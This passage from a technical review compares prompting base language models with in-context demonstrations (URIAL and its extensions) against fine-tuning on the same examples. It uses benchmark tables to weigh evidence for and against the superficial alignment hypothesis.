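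4. Drop the candidates that scored below a threshold (6.2), then try each remaining one as the fifth demonstration and keep the best.
5. Repeat for the sixth.

The search is "greedy" because it never reconsiders an earlier choice. It may miss a better set of three that leaves out the best single example, but testing every combination would take far too much computation. Most candidates improved the score as a fourth demonstration, but few did as a fifth or sixth.

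With the three new demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score rose from 6.95 to 7.81. Its instruct model scores 8.27, so the demonstrations closed about 65% of the gap. Mistral-7B-v0.2 rose from 6.99 to 7.43, which closed about 41% of the gap to its instruct model.

These figures are probably too favourable, because the search picks its demonstrations using the same 80 questions on which they are then tested. The highest of 100 noisy scores usually overstates how good the winner is. Using GPT-4 rather than GPT-4-Turbo for the final grades removes some of the luck in the grading, but not the luck in how well the demonstrations happen to suit these questions.

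An earlier search on Mistral-7B-v0.2 provides a check. It used Evol-Instruct, an older dataset of 70,000 examples. Zhao and colleagues tested the resulting prompts on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on two other base models, including a version of Llama-2-7B with a longer context. The table gives the first-turn MT-Bench score (MT) and the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate in percent (AE).

| Prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, MT | Mistral-7B-v0.2, AE | Llama-2-7B-80k, MT | Llama-2-7B-80k, AE | Mixtral-8x22B, MT | Mixtral-8x22B, AE |
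|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 6.99 | 8.09 | 5.19 | 1.81 | 8.28 | 14.77 |
| URIAL + 1 | 7.46 | 7.91 | 5.56 | 1.50 | 8.36 | 15.74 |
| URIAL + 2 | 7.69 | 8.38 | 5.57 | 1.84 | 7.79 | 13.20 |
| URIAL + 3 | 7.68 | 9.22 | 5.10 | 2.91 | 8.58 | 14.68 |

On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the first added demonstration raised the MT-Bench score by 0.47 and slightly lowered the AlpacaEval win rate. All three added demonstrations together raised the win rate by about one point, so the search helped, but only slightly. Ten random SkillMix examples reached a win rate of 14.86% on the same model. At least on AlpacaEval 2.0, the choice of dataset mattered far more than the search.

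The gains don't transfer reliably to the other models. Adding two demonstrations raises Llama-2-7B-80k's score by 0.38 points but lowers Mixtral's by 0.49, while adding three lowers Llama-2-7B-80k's by 0.09 and raises Mixtral's by 0.30. Getting the benefit would mean repeating the search for each new base model, which would take hundreds of benchmark runs and remove part of the appeal of a fixed prompt.

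### Demonstrations with a follow-up question

The search optimised only first answers, while most of URIAL's deficit is in the second turn. In the final version of the paper (April 2025), Zhao and colleagues extended the demonstrations to two turns, using GPT-4o to write the continuations. They tried this with URIAL's own demonstrations and with additional ones from SkillMix. The SkillMix rows below are for prompts with a separation tag.

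| Prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, first turn | Mistral-7B-v0.2, second turn | Llama-3.1-8B, first turn | Llama-3.1-8B, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 5.68 | 6.25 | 5.17 |
| URIAL | 6.99 | 5.55 | 6.95 | 5.31 |
| URIAL with two-turn demonstrations | 7.18 | 5.68 | 7.31 | 6.44 |
| URIAL + 3 two-turn SkillMix | 7.20 | 6.31 | 7.22 | 6.71 |
| URIAL + 6 two-turn SkillMix | 7.24 | 5.78 | 6.89 | 6.33 |
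| Instruct model, no demonstrations | 8.06 | 7.21 | 8.27 | 7.73 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the best of these prompts raises the second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.71 and closes 58% of the gap. This supports the suspicion that URIAL does badly on follow-up questions partly because its prompt contains none. Mistral-7B-v0.2 benefits less. Two-turn versions of URIAL's own demonstrations only bring its score back to the 5.68 it gets with no prompt, though three demonstrations from SkillMix raise it to 6.31. For both models, six demonstrations give worse results than three.

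The highest first-turn and second-turn scores for Llama-3.1-8B come from different prompts. Even if a single prompt achieved both, it would average 7.26, against 8.00 for the instruct model.

### A prompt that beat an instruct model

Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, improved the style of the demonstrations rather than increasing their number. To measure the effect of each candidate demonstration, they had the base model answer a set of questions with and without it, and GPT-4o graded both sets of answers on Just-Eval's six qualities. The average difference on each quality is the demonstration's "value impact" on that quality. They then took the 20 best candidates from a general dialogue dataset and the 20 best from a dataset of unsafe requests, and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in several styles.

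For the general demonstrations, the most effective rewrite combined a friendly tone, more detail, and a three-part structure of introduction, numbered points and summary. It raised the average impact from 0.18 to 1.02. The resulting style is close to that of the demonstrations Lin and colleagues wrote by hand for URIAL, and the example in Hua and colleagues' rewriting instructions is one of those demonstrations, about deep-frying a turkey.

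A search over combinations of demonstrations then produced three prompts with three demonstrations each. With the prompt that contains only general demonstrations, Mistral-7B-v0.1 averaged 6.74 on MT-Bench, above its instruct model's 6.59. With the other two, which include a refusal, it averaged 6.43 and 6.52, just below the instruct model.

So prompting can beat a developer's fine-tuning, but this was an easy case. Mistral-7B-v0.1 is one of the two base models for which URIAL came close to the instruct model in the nine-pair comparison, and its instruct model had no preference training. In Hua and colleagues' tests, plain URIAL scored 6.46 on MT-Bench and clearly beat the instruct model on Just-Eval (4.50 against 4.03). The winning prompt's advantage over URIAL comes entirely from the second turn, where it scores 6.22 against 5.44, even though its demonstrations have only one turn. It also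 lowers the Just-Eval safety score to 4.13, from 4.89 with URIAL. With Llama-2-7B, the same prompt scored only 4.93 on MT-Bench when graded by GPT-4o, while the instruct model had scored 6.53 when graded by GPT-4.

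## The same examples in the prompt or in the weights, and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The nine-pair comparison shows how far URIAL falls short of a developer's finished model. It doesn't isolate the difference between prompting and fine-tuning, because the instruct models learned from far more data. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected over a million human comparisons between answers for its chat models, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with new human preferences and fine-tuning examples. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, call a direct comparison of scores unfair for this reason. Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer test on Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B, giving both methods the same examples.

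### The comparison with equal data

Zhao et al. drew random examples from SkillMix and either put them in the prompt or fine-tuned the base model on them. The prompts held from 3 examples up to the limit of the context window, about 50 for Mistral and 250 for Llama. Fine-tuning used up to 4,000 examples, the whole dataset. They repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds for Mistral and three for Llama.

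On Mistral-7B-v0.2, prompting and fine-tuning had almost identical first-turn scores up to 50 examples. Beyond that, fine-tuning kept improving. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was ahead between 3 and 30 examples. Prompting reached its best first-turn score with 20 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or 4,000 to match it, about a hundred times as many.

That factor of a hundred may depend on the training recipe. For sets of 10 to 300 examples, Zhao and colleagues made six passes over the data in batches of 8. For 1,000 or more, they made 15 passes in batches of 128. Training therefore took roughly 230 weight updates for 300 examples but only about 120 for 1,000. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that batch size matters a lot when the dataset is small, so a better recipe might have let fine-tuning catch up with fewer examples.

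On the second turn, fine-tuning scored higher than prompting for both models, even though every SkillMix example has only one turn. With more examples, the fine-tuned Mistral model almost reached the instruct model's score, while the prompted model fell below the base model with no examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a prompted model overfits to the style of its demonstrations. The layout of the prompt may also contribute. In a list of unrelated questions, each with one answer, the next question is likely to be unrelated too. Fine-tuning presents each example separately, so it doesn't create this pattern. Llama-3.1-8B's gain from two-turn demonstrations fits this explanation, but Zhao and colleagues did not fine-tune on them, so the equal-data comparison covers only single-turn examples. It is also unclear whether the advantage extends to longer conversations, since LIMA, which also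 learned from single exchanges, often failed within three exchanges.

Both methods did significantly worse on both turns when Zhao and colleagues replaced SkillMix with Evol-Instruct, though fine-tuned Llama lost less than fine-tuned Mistral.

Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and found that models can generalise more flexibly from the prompt. Their tests measure what a model can infer from new information, whereas a follow-up question on MT-Bench mostly tests how it behaves in a conversation, so their finding is compatible with the MT-Bench result. Fine-tuning may be more dependable across models, though. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested learned an artificial language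 almost perfectly after fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, results varied widely, even within one model family.

### How much each method changes the model's predictions

Even where the scores are equal, the two methods affect the model differently. Zhao and colleagues measured this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For distributions *p* and *q* over the possible next tokens, it is

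KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as *p* puts more probability on tokens that are unlikely under *q*. With two possible tokens, for example, the divergence of a 90/10 split from a 50/50 split is about 0.37, using natural logarithms.

The team took 25 question-answer pairs from SkillMix and had the plain Mistral-7B-v0.2 base model predict each token of the answer, given the correct text up to that point. They compared its predictions with those of three adapted versions: the base model with URIAL, one fine-tuned on 3 examples, and one fine-tuned on 4,000. With URIAL, the divergence from the plain model's predictions was large for the first few tokens and then fell to about zero. With fine-tuning, it stayed above zero throughout, even after only 3 examples, and was larger after 4,000.

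The values are near zero partly because the base model is always given the start of a good answer, as in Lin and colleagues' token-by-token comparison. That start gives the model much of the guidance that the prompt would otherwise provide.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, found a similar pattern in Llama-2-7B, then tested it on answers that the models wrote themselves. They removed the demonstrations after the first ten tokens of each answer, keeping only some internal activations from the tokens that separate the question from the answer. These answers scored higher overall than answers written with the demonstrations in place throughout. So demonstrations seem to matter mainly at the start of an answer, although the saved activations may preserve part of their effect.

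The lasting divergence after fine-tuning isn't evidence of new abilities. On Mistral, three examples gave about the same first-turn score in the prompt as in the weights, even though the divergences were very different. KL divergence also counts changes in probability that leave the model's first choice the same. If fine-tuning mostly makes the model more confident in tokens it already preferred, the divergence will stay above zero while most first choices stay the same, as Lin and colleagues found.

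### Three readings of the hypothesis

People use the superficial alignment hypothesis to mean at least three things, which need different evidence:

- Pre-training supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and abilities.
- A few examples are enough to reach full performance.
- A prompt alone is enough, without any change to the weights.

Zhao and colleagues' results bear most directly on the claim about prompts. A prompt can produce a good first answer, but on follow-up questions it does worse than fine-tuning on the same examples. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* defends a weaker claim, that the base model's range of possible answers can cover the instruct model's. That may well be true, but a user needs the model to give good answers reliably.

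The evidence on whether a few examples are enough is mixed. Mistral kept improving as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 50 to 4,000, so 50 were not enough. But 4,000, a tiny number by developers' standards, brought it close to Mistral's instruct model.

None of these experiments traces where the knowledge came from. The second-turn result does hint at pre-training, since the examples included no follow-up questions.

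### What a base model can already do

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence about pre-training in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on LIMA's answers without the questions. On AlpacaEval, these answer-only models won about 43% of comparisons against the same base models fine-tuned on LIMA's full question-answer pairs, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base models won 2.4% and 4.7%. URIAL's demonstrations also work almost as well without their questions.

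Training on one narrow task also helped. Llama-2-7B won 22.9% of comparisons after training only on poems and 23.7% after training only on school mathematics. It won just 2.1% after training on chess games, because it answered almost everything with chess moves. Hewitt and colleagues reached 24.4% with no training by combining the base model's probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules make the answer more likely to end as it gets longer, penalise repetition, and adjust the probabilities of 15 words.

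Base models already seem to connect questions with suitable answers. Before tuning, Llama-2-7B gave the right answer a higher probability than another question's answer 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. Some of this ability could come from instruction data in Llama 2's pre-training, but OLMo-7B, whose developers did not deliberately include such data, gave similar results. But the opponents were only 7-billion-parameter models tuned on about 1,000 examples, so a model that wins 24% of the time is still far from a good assistant.

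Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that pre-training also limits what instruction tuning can achieve. They fine-tuned 90 models, using a mixture of 37 standard language tasks, and found that the scores correlate across tasks with those of base models that have examples in the prompt. These are some of the scores for Llama-2-13B:

| Task | Chance | Base model, examples in prompt | Fine-tuned model, no examples |
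|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in the fine-tuning data) | 33 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
| QNLI (related to the fine-tuning data) | 50 | 51.3 | 61.7 |
| SocialIQA (unrelated) | 33 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Tracking shuffled objects (unrelated) | 14 | 14.0 | 13.2 |

On the unrelated tasks the two methods do about equally well, and neither can track the objects. But fine-tuning does much better on SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. On QNLI, which was not in its training data, the fine-tuned model beats chance, while the prompted model barely does. The correlation is weak evidence for a shared limit, because it could arise if some tasks are easier for every model or if the tasks use different scoring scales.

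### Performance keeps growing with more examples

Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether a few examples are enough for tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, from 100 up to 10,000 or the end of the dataset. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), multi-step factual questions, coding, and instruction following (IFEval). The training sets for IFEval were Conifer, whose instructions contain many constraints, and the simpler Dolly.

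The score *P* grew with the number of examples *D* roughly as a power law, *P* = *aD*^(1/*b*). For Llama-3-8B on mathematics, *a* is 19.47 and *b* is 7.66, which gives about 36% at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500. Under this law, ten times as many examples always multiply the score by 10^(1/*b*). The table converts the published values of *b* into the relative gain from a tenfold increase:

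| Task | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35% | 59% | 52% |
| Multi-step questions | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Coding | 10% | 14% | 38% |
| IFEval, trained on Conifer | 21% | 28% | 26% |
| IFEval, trained on Dolly | 12% | 16% | 17% |

Accuracy shows no sign of levelling off after a few examples, though each further gain takes much more data. The exact form of the curve is less certain. Each fit rests on only a few dataset sizes, and a power law must eventually fail because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

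To find out what the extra examples improved, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the Llama 3 models' wrong answers on mathematics and multi-step questions. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. But the error counts can't show whether the models learned to reason better or to use an existing ability more reliably.

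Their results also raise a problem for benchmarks that use a model as judge. Llama-3-8B solved 14.7% of the mathematics problems after fine-tuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and 46.5% after fine-tuning on 1,000 mathematics examples. GPT-4o still preferred the LIMA model's answers in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics model's in 0.24%. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval also use GPT-4 models as judges, so similar grades for prompting and fine-tuning may hide differences in correctness.

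Fine-tuning can also add some knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training cutoff and fine-tuned the model on them. On questions that required one further step, such as naming the father of the year's most-streamed artist, the base model's accuracy rose from 12% to 37%. The accuracy of a version already trained on multi-step questions rose from 27% to 55%. These results rule out the claim that all knowledge comes from pre-training, but LIMA's hypothesis was only that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pre-training.

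### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Much of this disagreement is about how few examples count as "few" and how good a performance is good enough. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn both into numbers. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score. For a program that can use a model with weights θ, this is

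C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P with θ) ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ is the target score, and P is any program. The hypothesis is that many tasks need only a short program when a pre-trained model is available, but would need a long one otherwise.

No general procedure can find the shortest program, so the team built many programs and recorded their lengths and scores. Prompting programs store examples and put them in the context, while fine-tuning programs store examples and repeat the training on them before answering. Other programs store adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. The length excludes the model and the standard software libraries. The model compresses the stored examples, so text that it predicts well takes few bits. Program length puts prompting and fine-tuning on the same scale, as Zhao and colleagues did by counting examples.

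Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B on GSM8K, English-French translation and IFEval. Prompts did best among very short programs, using either plain examples or a version of URIAL with a task description and two examples. Fine-tuning on part of the data did best at medium lengths, and adapters did best at the longest.

They call the gains from prompting modest, but very short programs sometimes did much better. With a 4,358-bit program, Olmo3 32B reached 72.2% on GSM8K, while none of the three base models had exceeded 29.6% unaided. The program was probably a prompt, since it is so short, and most of its length is the script.

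Olmo3 7B needed far longer programs to reach its best scores: about 5 × 10⁶ bits on GSM8K (67.6%) and 2.5 × 10⁷ bits, or about 3 megabytes, on IFEval (68.5%). The post-trained models gained little from programs longer than 10⁴ bits, just over a kilobyte. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it much easier to access.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that the amount of information needed depends on the target score. A program of about 150 kilobytes brings Olmo3 32B to 78.4% on GSM8K. Their largest programs did not substantially improve on this, and they accept that reaching the maximum may take considerably more information. The two groups therefore agree on most of the facts, including that a little data raises scores a lot and more data can raise them further. Vergara-Browne and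 colleagues set no threshold for a "short" program or a "high" score, which avoids an arbitrary choice but makes their version of the hypothesis hard to refute.

The measured lengths are only upper bounds, as they point out, because a shorter program may always exist. These estimates can be very loose, as they are for SmolLM3. The best program for the pre-trained model scored 58.4% on GSM8K and was 5 × 10¹⁰ bits long, about the size of the whole model. A program of roughly that size could instead contain the post-trained weights, with which the team reached 82.8%.

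Two choices probably exaggerate the effect of post-training. The developers of SmolLM3 and Olmo3 had included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the drop in complexity. Their "pre-trained" models are also early checkpoints, from the end of the first training stage. After that checkpoint and before post-training, SmolLM3 trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens and Olmo3 7B on another 150 billion. The measured effect of post-training therefore includes whatever the models learned in between.

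A short program also isn't necessarily superficial in LIMA's sense. A few kilobytes can hold a friendly greeting and a numbered list, or worked solutions that show a model how to break a problem into steps. The bit counts support the view that adapting a pre-trained model takes little information, but they don't show that this information is only about format and style.
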